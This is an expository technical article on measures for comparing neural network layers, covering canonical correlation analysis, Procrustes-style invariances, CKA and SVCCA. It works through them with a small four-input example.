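# Canonical Correlation, Procrustes Distance and Shape Metrics for Comparing Neural Network Layers

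## What a comparison of two layers needs

An artificial neural network processes its input through a series of layers. Each layer takes in a list of numbers, combines them using weights learned in training, usually applies a simple nonlinear function to each result, and passes on the new list. The numbers in the new list are the layer's activations, and each position is a neuron. Training scores only the final output, so two networks that give the same answers may reach them by different internal steps. To compare a layer from each network, researchers feed both networks the same inputs, record the two layers' activations, and compute a score for how similar they are. In *Similarity of Neural Network Representations Revisited*, Kornblith, Norouzi and colleagues (2019) wanted to use such a score to find out whether networks of the same design develop similar layers from different random starts,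 and whether each layer of one network has an identifiable counterpart in another.

*Similarity of Neural Network Models* (Klabunde, Schumacher and colleagues, 2023) defines 53 similarity measures, some for layers and some for outputs. One family of layer scores uses canonical correlation analysis, a statistical method that Hotelling published in 1936. Orthogonal Procrustes distance is the gap that remains after rotating one layer to match the other as closely as possible. Generalized shape metrics extend that idea to other kinds of alignment. These scores can give conflicting results for the same pair of layers, in large part because each ignores different information about the layers.

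### The activation matrix

Running $m$ inputs through a network gives, for a layer with $n$ neurons, an $m \times n$ activation matrix $X$ with one row per input and one column per neuron. Each row is the layer's response to one input, a point in $n$-dimensional activation space, and each column is one neuron's response across all the inputs. A second layer gives a matrix $Y$ with the same inputs in the same row order, but possibly a different number of columns. Some scores accept matrices of different widths, but scores that subtract one matrix from the other do not, so their users either pad the narrower matrix with columns of zeros or reduce the wider one to its main directions. Convolutional layers produce a grid of responses for every image, so their activations need flattening first. One common way is to give each grid position in each image its own row and keep one column per channel.

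A very small case is enough to see how the scores work. Suppose there are four inputs: a cat by day, a cat by night, a truck by day and a truck by night. The pattern $a=(1,1,-1,-1)$ separates cats from trucks, and $b=(1,-1,1,-1)$ separates day from night. The reference layer has two neurons, and its activation matrix is

$$X=[3a,\;b]=\begin{pmatrix}3&1\\3&-1\\-3&1\\-3&-1\end{pmatrix}.$$

The first neuron responds strongly to the kind of object, and the second responds weakly to the time of day. Plotted as points, the four inputs form the corners of a rectangle six units long and two wide.

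Nearly all the scores begin with centring, which subtracts each column's mean so that every neuron's activations average zero over the inputs. The columns of $X$ are already centred. Klabunde and colleagues point out that the choice to centre has consequences, because it assumes that adding a constant to a neuron's activations makes no difference worth measuring.

This report repeatedly uses three pieces of matrix algebra. The Frobenius norm $\|X\|_F$ is the square root of the sum of the squared entries, which is the length of the matrix read as one long vector. The singular value decomposition writes any matrix as $X=USV^\top$, where the columns of $U$ and of $V$ are perpendicular unit vectors and $S$ is diagonal with non-negative entries, the singular values. For a centred activation matrix, the columns of $V$ are the main directions in activation space, the singular values measure the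 spread along each direction, and the columns of $U$ give the relative positions of the inputs along them. The nuclear norm $\|X\|_*$ is the sum of the singular values, and the Frobenius norm is also the square root of the sum of their squares. The layer $X$ has singular values 6 and 2, so its nuclear norm is 8 and its Frobenius norm is $\sqrt{40}$, about 6.3.

### Why neurons do not pair off

Subtracting one matrix from the other and taking the norm, $\|X-Y\|_F$, fails as a way to compare two layers of equal width. *Generalized Shape Metrics on Neural Representations* (Williams, Kornblith and colleagues, 2021) explains that the inputs correspond across the two networks, but the neurons do not. Swapping the two neurons of $X$ gives the matrix $[b,3a]$. The distance from $X$ to this reordered copy is $\sqrt{80}$, about 8.9, even though the layer itself has not changed. A layer of all zeros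 would be closer to $X$, at 6.3.

Reordering a layer's neurons doesn't change the network's output if the next layer's weights are reordered to match. In *On the Symmetries of Deep Learning Models and their Internal Representations*, Godfrey, Brown and colleagues (2022) worked out exactly which linear changes made before a layer's nonlinear function can be undone by a linear change after it. The sigmoid, an S-shaped function, allows only reordering. ReLU, which replaces negative numbers with zero, also allows multiplying each neuron by its own positive constant. A layer with no nonlinear function allows any reversible linear mixing.

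The evidence suggests, though not overwhelmingly, that the neurons of two trained networks do not match one to one, even after reordering. Godfrey and colleagues joined the early layers of one image classifier to the late layers of another that had started from different random weights, and allowed only reordering and positive rescaling of neurons at the join. At most layers the combined network lost less than about 10 per cent in accuracy. A join that could mix neurons freely did enough better for them to conclude that the neurons of one network are not simply a reordered version of the other's. In 2018, Wang and colleagues looked for groups of neurons in two networks that could reproduce each other through linear combinations. According to Kornblith and colleagues, the largest such groups in the intermediate layers were very small. A useful score therefore has to compare whole layers, and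 its designer has to decide how much rearrangement it should ignore.

### The ladder of transformations

A measure is invariant to a transformation if applying the transformation to a layer leaves the score unchanged. The table lists the usual classes of transformations from the strictest notion of sameness to the loosest, and each class includes all those above it.

| Transformations ignored | New matrix | What stays the same |
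|---|---|---|
| Permutation of neurons | $XP$, with $P$ a reordering | Each neuron's own response pattern |
| Orthogonal transformation | $XQ$, with $Q^\top Q=I$ | All distances and angles between inputs |
| Orthogonal plus isotropic scaling | $sXQ$, with $s>0$ | Angles, and the ratios of distances |
| Invertible linear | $XA$, with $A$ invertible | The patterns that linear mixtures of neurons can produce |
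| Affine | $XA$ plus the same constant row for every input | The same patterns, after centring |

An orthogonal transformation is a rotation or reflection of activation space. It can mix all the neurons, leaving no column unchanged, but it preserves the shape of the cloud of input points. Isotropic scaling multiplies every activation by the same positive number, which enlarges or shrinks the cloud evenly. An invertible linear transformation can stretch the cloud in one direction and squash it in another, but cannot flatten it. An affine transformation adds a constant shift, which centring removes, so the last two rows of the table are equivalent for centred matrices.

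It looks as though there should be a further step between the third and the fourth, where a measure would ignore rotations and also ignore the units of each separate feature. There is no such step. The singular value decomposition applies to the transformation $A$ as much as to the data: any invertible $A$ equals $USV^\top$, with $U$ and $V$ orthogonal and $S$ a diagonal matrix of positive numbers. Then

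$$XA=\big((XU)\,S\big)V^\top.$$

Multiplying the layer by $A$ rotates it, rescales each of the new features separately, and rotates it again. If neither rotating nor rescaling features can change a score, then multiplying by any $A$ cannot change it either. For example, turning $X=[3a,b]$ into $[3a+b,b]$ looks like neither a rotation nor a rescaling, but it can be done with a rotation, a rescaling along the rotated axes, and a second rotation.

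A measure that ignores both rotations and separate rescalings of individual neurons must ignore every invertible linear map. Kornblith and colleagues use this fact to explain why isotropic scaling is the only kind of scaling they want a measure to ignore. It also complicates comparisons of ReLU networks. Such a network can rescale any neuron without changing the network's output, so one might want a measure to ignore those rescalings. The orthogonal measures instead treat the relative scale of neurons as information.

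How freely a layer can be transformed without changing the network's output depends on where the transformation is applied. After the nonlinear function, one can multiply the activations by any invertible $A$ and the next weights by $A^{-1}$, and the two cancel. *Gauge Freedom and Metric Dependence in Neural Representation Spaces* (2026) tested this on a hidden layer. The network's predictions stayed the same and its raw outputs moved by at most about 0.000015, but the angles between inputs and the lists of nearest neighbours changed substantially. Before the nonlinear function there is much less freedom. Godfrey and colleagues altered a layer at that point in a small image classifier, froze everything up to it and retrained the rest. The network recovered far better from a random reordering and rescaling than from a random rotation. Neither result singles out one step of the ladder as correct,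 and researchers still choose differently. *Logit Distance Bounds Representational Similarity* (2026) prefers linear invariance for its theoretical purposes, while *Scalable and Interpretable Representation Alignment with Ordinal Similarity* (2026) rejects it in favour of invariance to shifts, rotations and isotropic scaling.

### When a score is a distance

Choosing an invariance sorts all layers into equivalence classes. The class of $X$ contains every matrix that the permitted transformations can produce from it. With permutations alone, the class has two members, $[3a,b]$ and $[b,3a]$. With orthogonal transformations, it contains every rotated or reflected copy of the rectangle. With invertible linear maps, it also contains the square $[a,b]$ and every other two-neuron layer whose columns are mixtures of $a$ and $b$, neither of which is a multiple of the other. A measure with the chosen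 invariance therefore gives the same result for every member of a class.

This changes what one can ask of a distance. A metric $d$, in the form that Williams and colleagues use, satisfies the following for all layers $X$, $Y$ and $M$:

- Equivalence: $d(X,Y)=0$ exactly when $X$ and $Y$ belong to the same class.
- Symmetry: the distance from $X$ to $Y$ is the same as the distance from $Y$ to $X$.
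- Triangle inequality: a detour through a third layer $M$ is never shorter than the direct route, so $d(X,M)+d(M,Y)\ge d(X,Y)$.

The textbook version of the first condition allows zero distance only when $X$ and $Y$ are identical. The relaxed version makes $d$ a metric on classes of equivalent matrices rather than on individual matrices. Similarly, the angle between two arrows is zero whenever they point in the same direction, whatever their lengths, so it is a metric on directions rather than on arrows.

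The triangle inequality matters most when comparing many networks. If two layers are both close to a third, the inequality guarantees that they are reasonably close to each other, so putting all three in one cluster is justified. A score without that guarantee can still rank candidate matches for a single layer well. Many scores are similarities, which rise towards 1 as layers become more alike, and turning one into a distance takes some care.

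### Two comparators

Two further scores serve as points of reference for the rest. Linear centred kernel alignment, or linear CKA, is

$$\mathrm{CKA}(X,Y)=\frac{\|Y^\top X\|_F^2}{\|X^\top X\|_F\,\|Y^\top Y\|_F}.$$

Kornblith and colleagues, who brought CKA to the comparison of networks, show that the numerator can also be computed from similarities between inputs. Each layer has a table of dot products between every pair of inputs. In $X$, for example, the cat by day has a dot product of 8 with the cat by night and of −8 with the truck by day. Multiplying the tables for $X$ and $Y$ entry by entry and adding up the results gives the numerator. CKA is thus the cosine of the angle between two tables of input similarities, and it does not require matching neurons. Rotating a layer does not change its dot products, and the denominator cancels any overall change of size, so CKA is on the third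 step of the ladder, although rescaling a single neuron does change it.

Linear regression instead predicts each neuron of $X$ as a weighted sum of the neurons of $Y$ and reports the share of variance that the best fit explains:

$$R^2_{\mathrm{LR}}=1-\frac{\min_B\|X-YB\|_F^2}{\|X\|_F^2}=\frac{\|Q_Y^\top X\|_F^2}{\|X\|_F^2}.$$

Here $B$ holds the regression weights, and $Q_Y$ is any set of perpendicular unit columns that spans the same space as the columns of $Y$. An invertible linear change to $Y$ doesn't affect the score, because the regression can undo it. Such a change to $X$ can affect the score, because neurons with larger activations count for more. The score therefore depends on which layer is used to predict the other. For example, if a layer has only the neuron $a$, the reference layer $X$ predicts it perfectly, for a score of 1. In the other direction, $a$ accounts for only 36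 of the 40 units of squared activation in $X$, for a score of 0.9. This violates the symmetry condition, so $R^2$ cannot yield a metric without modification.

### Two candidates for one layer

Now suppose that $X$ comes from one network and that a second network has two layers which might correspond to it. They need one more pattern, $c=(1,-1,-1,1)$, which is positive for the cat by day and the truck by night and negative for the other two inputs. The patterns $a$, $b$ and $c$ all average zero, and all are uncorrelated with one another. The candidates are

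$$Z=[a,\;3b]\qquad\text{and}\qquad W=[3a,\;c].$$

$Z$ has the same two directions as $X$ with the variances swapped. Dividing the first neuron of $X$ by three and multiplying the second by three gives $Z$. Any weighted sum of the neurons in $X$ can therefore be computed from $Z$ with different weights. But the arrangement of the inputs has changed. The two cats are 2 units apart in $X$ and 6 in $Z$, while the cat and truck by day are 6 apart in $X$ and 2 in $Z$.

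$W$ keeps the strong neuron of $X$ exactly, and with it 90 per cent of the variance. The two cats are again 2 units apart, and both are far from the trucks. But the weak neuron in $W$ is uncorrelated with the time of day, and no weighted sum of the neurons in $W$ will separate day from night.

The matrices $X$, $Z$ and $W$ all have singular values 6 and 2, so we cannot use their overall size or spread to decide whether $Z$ or $W$ corresponds to $X$.

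## Canonical correlation between two layers

One way to choose between $Z$ and $W$ is to look for signals that each shares with $X$. A weighted sum of a layer's neurons gives one number per input, and the next layer computes its activations from such sums. If a weighted sum in one layer rises and falls with a weighted sum in the other across the inputs, the two layers share a signal, even if no neuron in one resembles any neuron in the other. Canonical correlation analysis (CCA) finds the best-matched sums and measures how strongly they correlate.

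Hotelling (1936), in *Relations Between Two Sets of Variates*, devised canonical correlation for problems such as relating people's scores on several mental tests to several measurements of their bodies. He wanted results that did not depend on how the investigator recorded each set. For example, one investigator might record shoulder height and the distance from the shoulder to the top of the head, while another might record shoulder height and full stature. Each pair is a linear transformation of the other, so Hotelling's correlations are the same for both. Raghu, Gilmer and colleagues (2017), in *SVCCA*, used the method to compare layers of deep networks, which by their account nobody had done before.

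### One pair of directions at a time

Take two centred activation matrices $X$ and $Y$ with the same inputs. A list of weights $w$, one for each neuron of $X$, picks out a direction in activation space. The product $Xw$ is a readout of the layer, the value of that weighted sum for every input. Because the columns are centred, the correlation between a readout of $X$ and a readout of $Y$ is

$$\mathrm{corr}(Xw,Yv)=\frac{(Xw)^\top(Yv)}{\|Xw\|\,\|Yv\|}.$$

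The first canonical correlation, $\rho_1$, is the largest correlation that any choice of $w$ and $v$ can reach. It is never negative, since reversing the sign of $v$ reverses the sign of the correlation.

To find $\rho_2$, we search again for the best-correlated pair, but require each new readout to be uncorrelated with the first readout of the same layer. Without this condition, the search would return the first pair again. We repeat the search until the narrower layer has no readouts left that are uncorrelated with all the earlier ones. If no neuron is a weighted sum of the others in its layer, this gives $p$ correlations, where $p$ is the width of the narrower layer. Requiring perpendicular weight vectors would not be enough, because they can give strongly correlated readouts if the neurons themselves are correlated.

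For $X=[3a,b]$ and $W=[3a,c]$, putting all the weight on the first neuron of each layer gives the same readout, so $\rho_1=1$. The next readout of each layer must be uncorrelated with $a$, which leaves only multiples of $b$ for $X$ and multiples of $c$ for $W$. Since $b$ and $c$ are uncorrelated, $\rho_2=0$. For $X$ and $Z=[a,3b]$, every readout of one layer is also a readout of the other. All of these readouts tie at the first step, and any choice leaves another perfect match for the second, so both correlations are 1.

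### Whitening gives all the correlations at once

In practice nobody has to search for the pairs one after another. Whitening a layer rescales it so that every direction has equal variance and no two directions are correlated. With the singular value decomposition $X=USV^\top$, it amounts to setting every singular value to 1:

$$Q_X=UV^\top,\qquad Q_X^\top Q_X=I.$$

Whitening turns the rectangle of points in $X$, six units by two, into a square with sides of length 1. It leaves the set of readouts alone, since any $Xw$ equals $Q_Xg$ with $g=VSV^\top w$. The length of the readout is now simply the length of $g$. If $Yv=Q_Yh$ in the same way, then

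$$\mathrm{corr}(Xw,Yv)=\frac{g^\top C\,h}{\|g\|\,\|h\|},\qquad C=Q_X^\top Q_Y.$$

For unit vectors $g$ and $h$, the largest value of $g^\top Ch$ is the largest singular value of $C$, and the first pair of singular vectors attains it. Because $(Q_Xg_1)^\top(Q_Xg_2)=g_1^\top g_2$, two readouts are uncorrelated exactly when their $g$ vectors are perpendicular. The second step therefore maximises $g^\top Ch$ over unit vectors perpendicular to the first pair, which gives the second singular value, and so on. One singular value decomposition of $C$ gives all of $\rho_1,\dots,\rho_p$.

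Morcos, Raghu and Bengio (2018), in *Insights on representational similarity in neural networks with canonical correlation*, write the same matrix in terms of covariances as $\Sigma_{XX}^{-1/2}\Sigma_{XY}\Sigma_{YY}^{-1/2}$, where the inverse square roots whiten the activations. Hotelling had also proved, using determinants, that each canonical readout correlates with its partner in the other set and with no other canonical readout, so the full table of correlations between the neurons of two layers reduces to $p$ numbers.

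In the example, $X$ and $Z$ whiten to the same matrix, $[a/2,\;b/2]$, so $C$ is the identity and both its singular values are 1. $W$ whitens to $[a/2,\;c/2]$, and its cross-product with the whitened $X$ has a 1 in the first diagonal entry and zeros elsewhere.

### Layers as subspaces

So far we have treated each input as a point in a space with one axis per neuron. We can also use the same table to treat each neuron as a vector in a space with one axis per input. Raghu and colleagues define a layer as the subspace spanned by its neurons' vectors, which is the set of all the layer's readouts.

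The correlation between two centred readouts is the cosine of the angle between their arrows. The first canonical correlation, $\rho_1$, is therefore the cosine of the smallest angle between an arrow in one subspace and an arrow in the other, and the later correlations are cosines of the angles that remain after setting the earlier pairs aside. The mathematician Camille Jordan introduced these angles, now called principal angles, in 1875, and Hotelling pointed out the connection in his paper. Björck and Golub (1973), in *Numerical methods for computing angles between linear subspaces*, developed accurate ways to calculate them and gave canonical correlations as an important application.

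Four inputs give a four-dimensional space, and centring removes one dimension, leaving three perpendicular axes along $a$, $b$ and $c$. The neurons of $X$ span the plane of $a$ and $b$, like the floor of a room. $Z$ spans the same floor, so both angles between $X$ and $Z$ are zero. $W$ spans the plane of $a$ and $c$, a wall that meets the floor along $a$, so the angles between $X$ and $W$ are 0 and 90 degrees, with cosines 1 and 0. Any two planes through the origin of a three-dimensional space share a line, so $\rho_1$ would be 1 for any two-neuron layers on these four inputs. Real comparisons therefore need many more inputs than neurons.

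Canonical correlation ignores how strongly a layer responds along each direction, because it compares only the subspaces that the layers span. It therefore discards the fact that $X$ responds three times as strongly to cats and trucks as to day and night.

### Mean CCA and mean squared CCA

To rank candidate layers one needs a single number, and researchers usually take an average. Kornblith and colleagues use two:

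$$\bar\rho_{\mathrm{CCA}}=\frac{1}{p}\sum_{i=1}^{p}\rho_i=\frac{\|Q_Y^\top Q_X\|_*}{p},\qquad
R^2_{\mathrm{CCA}}=\frac{1}{p}\sum_{i=1}^{p}\rho_i^2=\frac{\|Q_Y^\top Q_X\|_F^2}{p}.$$

The first is mean CCA, which Raghu and colleagues had used, and the second is mean squared CCA. Statisticians call the second Yanai's GCD measure, and some statistical packages report the sum of squared correlations, before dividing by $p$, as Pillai's trace. If $X$ is the narrower layer, whitening it before predicting it from $Y$ turns the linear regression score from the previous section, $R^2_{\mathrm{LR}}$, into mean squared CCA, $R^2_{\mathrm{CCA}}$, because every direction in $X$ then counts equally.

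In the worked example, both averages are 1 for $X$ and $Z$ and 0.5 for $X$ and $W$, so $Z$ is the closer match to $X$ by either measure. The averages differ when a canonical correlation is strictly between 0 and 1, because squaring makes it smaller. For example, the layer $[3a,\;b+c]$ has a second neuron that separates day from night for cats and stays at zero for trucks. That neuron has a correlation of about 0.71 with $b$, so mean CCA with $X$ is 0.85 and mean squared CCA is 0.75.

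Mean CCA divides by the narrower layer's width, so a score of 1 means only that the smaller subspace lies inside the larger. For example, a layer with the single neuron $a$ has one canonical correlation with $X$, equal to 1, so its mean CCA with $X$ is also 1, even though the layer does not encode the time of day. Hotelling instead summarised the correlations by their product, which would be 0 for $X$ and $W$ because a single unmatched direction makes it 0.

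### Why invertible maps change nothing

Suppose an invertible matrix $A$ transforms the layer $X$ into $XA$. A readout of the new layer is $(XA)w=X(Aw)$, which is a readout of the old layer with weights $Aw$. Any old readout $Xu$ is also a readout of the new layer, with weights $A^{-1}u$. The two layers therefore have the same readouts, so each maximisation runs over the same candidates and returns the same correlation. The same holds for $Y$, and centring removes any constant shift. All the $\rho_i$, and any average of them, are therefore invariant to invertible affine transformations of either layer.

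Raghu and colleagues claim this invariance but write out the algebra only for orthogonal maps. Kornblith and colleagues prove the general case by showing that whitened $X$ and whitened $XA$ differ by an orthogonal transformation, which cannot change the singular values of $C$.

Conversely, Hotelling proved that any function of the variances and covariances of two sets of variables that is unchanged by invertible linear maps of each set depends only on the canonical correlations. A score with this invariance can be the mean, product or maximum of the $\rho_i$, for example, but it cannot use any other information from the covariances. In particular, it cannot give extra weight to a layer's high-variance directions.

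### The argument from the next layer's weights

Hotelling wanted the invariance because his variables were a matter of convention, and nobody's choice between recording stature and recording head height says anything about human bodies. The scale of a neuron is a product of training, so for networks the invariance needs a different justification. The usual one is the cancellation described earlier, in which the next layer's weights undo an invertible map $A$. For a next layer with weights $\Theta$, an added constant $\beta$ and a nonlinear function $\sigma$,

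$$\sigma\big((XA)(A^{-1}\Theta)+\beta\big)=\sigma(X\Theta+\beta).$$

With suitable weights in the next layer, the network's output is the same for every possible input whether that layer receives $X$ or $Z$. For example, a neuron that computes $3a+b$ from $X$ with weights 1 and 1 can compute it from $Z$ with weights 3 and ⅓. Morcos and colleagues consider CCA especially well suited to neural networks because a layer's activations typically go through an affine transformation before later use.

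The algebra is correct as long as $A$ is applied after the layer's nonlinear function and every later part of the network that takes input from the layer adjusts for the change. It shows that replacing $X$ with $XA$ need not change what the network does. It also shows that a perfect mean CCA between layers of equal width means any weighted sum of one layer's activations can be written as a weighted sum of the other's.

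Two networks with perfectly correlated layers can still behave differently, because the second network has its own next-layer weights, which may not compensate for $A$. If the neuron in the example kept its weights of 1 and 1, it would compute $a+3b$ from $Z$ instead of $3a+b$. The algebra also doesn't account for how large the compensating weights must be. If $A$ shrinks a direction a thousandfold, the next weights have to grow a thousandfold to recover it, which also amplifies any noise in the activations.

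Morcos and colleagues found some experimental support for ignoring linear transformations. They trained groups of five networks on CIFAR-10, a standard set of small photographs in ten classes, with either the true labels or randomly shuffled ones. Under a weighted form of CCA, late layers were more similar among networks trained on true labels than among those trained on shuffled labels. Plain Euclidean and cosine distances did not show this difference, which Morcos and colleagues attributed to each network having learned a different linear transformation of a similar solution. This is good evidence that a score needs some form of alignment. But plain Euclidean distance fails even when two layers differ only in the order of their neurons, so we cannot tell from this experiment whether ignoring only rotations would have been enough.

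### Training depends on scale

Batch normalisation, a common step in image networks, rescales and shifts each neuron separately. Raghu and colleagues found almost perfect similarity between each batch normalisation layer and the layer before it, as expected from a CCA-based score. Kornblith and colleagues cite the popularity of batch normalisation as a sign that scale matters, because that popularity would be hard to explain if linear rescaling made no difference to training.

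Their main objection concerns gradient descent, the standard training method, which changes the weights in small steps that reduce the error. Even a linear model trained this way learns first along the directions in which its input varies most. Suppose a linear model receives $X$, starts with all weights at zero, and has to produce the target $a+b$. If training minimizes half the summed squared error with a step size of 1/40, each step removes 90 per cent of the remaining error in the $a$ part and 10 per cent in the $b$ part. After five steps the output is very nearly $a+0.41b$. The same procedure on $Z$ gives $0.41a+b$. With unlimited training both models would arrive at $a+b$, but stopping early produces a different function for each layer, even though mean CCA between the layers is 1.

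Rotating $X$ would not change the model's output at any step of gradient descent. Kornblith and colleagues therefore argue that a similarity measure should be invariant to orthogonal transformations but not to other invertible linear transformations. They add that scale affects the final solution in overparameterized models, and that similar results hold for infinitely wide networks.

The objection shows that $X$ and $XA$ are not interchangeable for further learning, and later layers in a network learn from earlier ones throughout training. It does not affect the algebraic argument about a finished network, which holds the function fixed and does not depend on how the weights were learned. Taken strictly, the objection would also count against orthogonal invariance in many real networks, because Adam, a widely used training method that adapts the step size for each weight separately, does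 not treat rotated inputs alike.

### What recurs across random starts

The other objection from 2019 is empirical. Invariance to linear maps makes the scale of each direction irrelevant, but scale is consistent from one network to the next. Kornblith and colleagues took the same intermediate layer from two networks with different random initialisations. They coloured each CIFAR-10 test image by its position along the two highest-variance directions of one network and plotted it by its position along the corresponding directions of the other. The two arrangements were similar, and so were the distances between images, which depend mostly on these high-variance directions. Methods for image generation and style transfer already use such distances to measure how alike two images look.

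In a further analysis of two networks, the shared directions were mainly those with the most variance, and there were far fewer of them than neurons. The last layer before the output had 64 neurons but only about 10 shared dimensions, the same as the number of classes. Mean CCA weights every direction equally, so the unshared directions lower it. If 10 directions matched perfectly and the other 54 not at all, mean CCA would be 0.16.

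Mean CCA also cannot distinguish a match in high-variance directions from a match in low-variance ones. It is 0.5 between $X$ and $W$, which share the pattern that accounts for 90 per cent of the variance in $X$. It is also 0.5 between $X$ and the layer $[3c,\;b]$, which share only the pattern that accounts for the other 10 per cent.

An experiment by Kornblith and colleagues bears on the dispute more directly. They trained ten Transformers, the type of network behind most language models, to translate English into German. The encoder, which reads the source sentence, alternates between two kinds of sublayer, and each sublayer multiplies every neuron by a separate learned constant before its main computation. Linear CKA computed after this multiplication showed an alternating pattern that matched the two kinds of sublayer and appeared consistently across networks. CCA gave identical values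 before and after the multiplication, as it must, and did not show the pattern. The next-layer argument applies exactly here, because the weights that follow could have absorbed the constants, yet the scale still carried information. Even without that information, CCA matched most sublayers to their counterparts.

These findings suggest that a layer's variances are unlikely to be mere accidents of random initialization, but they do not show that low-variance directions are unimportant. The weak neuron in $X$ carries only 10 per cent of the variance, yet without it the cat by day and the cat by night would have identical activations, and no later layer could distinguish them. The evidence of recurrence also comes mostly from small image classifiers.

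### Between CCA and CKA

Kornblith and colleagues show how close the two positions are mathematically. Let $u_i$ be the columns of $U$ for $X$ and $u'_j$ those for $Y$, and let $\lambda_i$ and $\lambda'_j$ be the squared singular values. Mean squared CCA and linear CKA are then

$$R^2_{\mathrm{CCA}}=\frac{1}{p}\sum_{i,j}(u_i^\top u'_j)^2,\qquad
\mathrm{CKA}=\frac{\sum_{i,j}\lambda_i\lambda'_j\,(u_i^\top u'_j)^2}{\sqrt{\sum_i\lambda_i^2}\,\sqrt{\sum_j\lambda_j'^2}}.$$

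Both add up squared cosines between the main patterns of the two layers. CKA weights each term by the variance behind it, and CCA counts them all equally. A variant called canonical ridge, which dates from 1976, lies in between. It whitens only partially, which has the effect of replacing each $\lambda$ in the CKA formula with $\lambda/(\lambda+\kappa)$, where $\kappa\ge 0$ is a constant that the user chooses. For layers of equal width, $\kappa=0$ gives mean squared CCA, and as $\kappa$ grows the score approaches linear CKA. The squared singular values in the example are 36 and 4, which gives these scores:

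| $\kappa$ | $X$ and $Z$ | $X$ and $W$ |
|---|---|---|
| 0 (mean squared CCA) | 1.00 | 0.50 |
| 4 | 0.85 | 0.76 |
| 36 | 0.38 | 0.96 |
| Unlimited (linear CKA) | 0.22 | 0.99 |

The ranking of the two candidates reverses when $\kappa$ is about 5.1, and nothing in the three activation matrices justifies choosing a value on one side rather than the other. Kornblith and colleagues decided against the ridge version for exploratory work. Choosing $\kappa$ by testing on held-out data would take a lot of computation, and the result would depend on the sample size. Also, a value of $\kappa$ that makes one layer better at predicting another doesn't necessarily make the score a better measure of similarity.

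## SVCCA and projection-weighted CCA

Mean CCA weights every direction equally, so tiny responses can affect it as much as large ones. For example, the layers $[3a,\;0.01b]$ and $[3a,\;0.01c]$ differ by no more than 0.02 in any entry, yet the mean CCA between them is 0.5. If the tiny responses are noise, one of the two correlations in that average comes from noise.

Canonical ridge reduces the problem but requires choosing a constant. Raghu and colleagues had already proposed a simpler remedy in 2017, singular vector canonical correlation analysis (SVCCA), which discards each layer's low-variance directions before computing any correlations. In 2018, Morcos and colleagues, including Raghu, proposed projection-weighted CCA (PWCCA), which keeps all the directions but gives the less important ones less weight in the average.

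### Cutting off the small directions

SVCCA takes two centred activation matrices with singular value decompositions $X=USV^\top$ and $Y=U'S'V'^\top$, and a threshold $\tau$.

1. Find the smallest number of directions $k$ that carries at least a share $\tau$ of the variance in $X$:
$$\frac{\sum_{i\le k}s_i^2}{\sum_i s_i^2}\ge\tau.$$
Find $k'$ for $Y$ in the same way.
2. Keep the first $k$ columns of $U$ and the first $k'$ columns of $U'$, and discard the rest.
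3. Compute the canonical correlations between the two reduced layers and average them:
$$\bar\rho_{\mathrm{SVCCA}}=\frac{\|U_k^\top U'_{k'}\|_*}{\min(k,k')}.$$

The columns of $U$ are uncorrelated and have unit length, so the last step needs no further whitening. Raghu and colleagues generally set $\tau$ to 0.99, which keeps 99 per cent of the variance.

Suppose two layers have 200 directions each, of which 50 match perfectly and 150 are independent noise. Ignoring chance correlations, mean CCA is 0.25. If the noise makes up less than 1 per cent of the variance, SVCCA removes it and the score rises to about 1. If the noise directions have high variance, SVCCA keeps them and the score stays at 0.25.

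Raghu and colleagues motivate the method with a slightly different case, in which a layer with only the 50 shared directions is compared with a layer that has 200. The average covers 50 correlations, all equal to 1, whether the other 150 directions are noise or useful signals. Only the number of directions SVCCA retains distinguishes these two possibilities, so a study that reports the average alone loses that information.

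In the worked example, the largest direction carries 90 per cent of the variance in each of $X$, $Z$ and $W$. A 99 per cent threshold keeps both directions, so SVCCA gives the same scores as mean CCA: 1 for $X$ and $Z$, and 0.5 for $X$ and $W$. An 85 per cent threshold keeps only the largest direction, which is $a$ in $X$ and $W$ but $b$ in $Z$. The score for $X$ and $Z$ drops to 0, and the score for $X$ and $W$ rises to 1. The choice of threshold therefore determines whether $Z$ or $W$ scores as more similar to $X$.

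The definition of the threshold can matter as much as its value. In their main text, Raghu and colleagues describe it as a share of variance, which is computed from squared singular values, but the formula in their appendix sums the singular values without squaring them. By that formula, the largest direction of $X$ accounts for only 6 of 8 units, or 75 per cent, so an 85 per cent threshold would keep both directions and $Z$ would still win.

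### When the invariance survives the cut

SVCCA similarity does not change when a layer is rotated, reflected or multiplied by a positive number, because these transformations change neither the columns of $U$ nor the share of variance along each direction. Raghu and colleagues also describe SVCCA as invariant to affine transformations, as canonical correlation is, but Kornblith and colleagues point out that this holds only if the retained subspace does not change.

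An invertible linear map can turn a low-variance direction into a high-variance one, and vice versa. The map from $X$ to $Z$ does this, so the two layers retain different subspaces at the 85 per cent threshold. At 99 per cent, both layers retain both directions, and the map does not affect the score.

The score can also jump after a very small change to a layer. At the 99 per cent threshold, SVCCA keeps both directions of the layer $[9.9a,\;b]$, which scores 0.5 with $W$. If the layer changes to $[10a,\;b]$, SVCCA keeps only $a$, because $a$ now carries just over 99 per cent of the layer's variance, and the score with $W$ rises to 1.

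Raghu and colleagues noticed a mild form of this effect in their batch normalisation results. They attributed the slightly imperfect similarity to the rescaling, which changes the directions that make up the top 99 per cent of the variance. Kornblith and colleagues later tried SVCCA with a range of thresholds on small image classifiers, but found no threshold that showed how the layers of two networks correspond.

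### Convolutional layers

A convolutional layer applies the same set of filters at every position in an image. Each filter produces one channel, a grid of responses with height $h$ and width $w$. With $c$ channels and $d$ images, the layer produces $hwcd$ numbers, and Raghu and colleagues describe two ways to arrange them in a table.

To compare two versions of the same layer, such as one layer at two stages of training, they use the flattening from the first section, which gives a matrix with $hwd$ rows and $c$ columns. The rows correspond because a given position receives the same patch of the image in both versions. Patches in layers at different depths have no natural correspondence, so for these layers they treat each image as one input and each position in each channel as a separate neuron, which gives $d$ rows and $hwc$ columns. For 10,000 images and a layer with 64 channels on a 16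 by 16 grid, the first matrix is 2,560,000 by 64 and the second is 10,000 by 16,384. Morcos and colleagues used a third arrangement in their comparison of true and shuffled labels. They averaged each channel over the whole grid, which leaves one row per image and one column per channel but removes all information about where in the image a filter responded.

Analysing the wide matrix takes a lot of computation, because its covariance matrix has 16,384 rows and columns in this example. Raghu and colleagues reduced the computation by using the discrete Fourier transform, which rewrites a grid of responses as a sum of wave patterns of different spatial frequencies. The transform is the complex-number counterpart of a rotation, so it leaves the canonical correlations unchanged.

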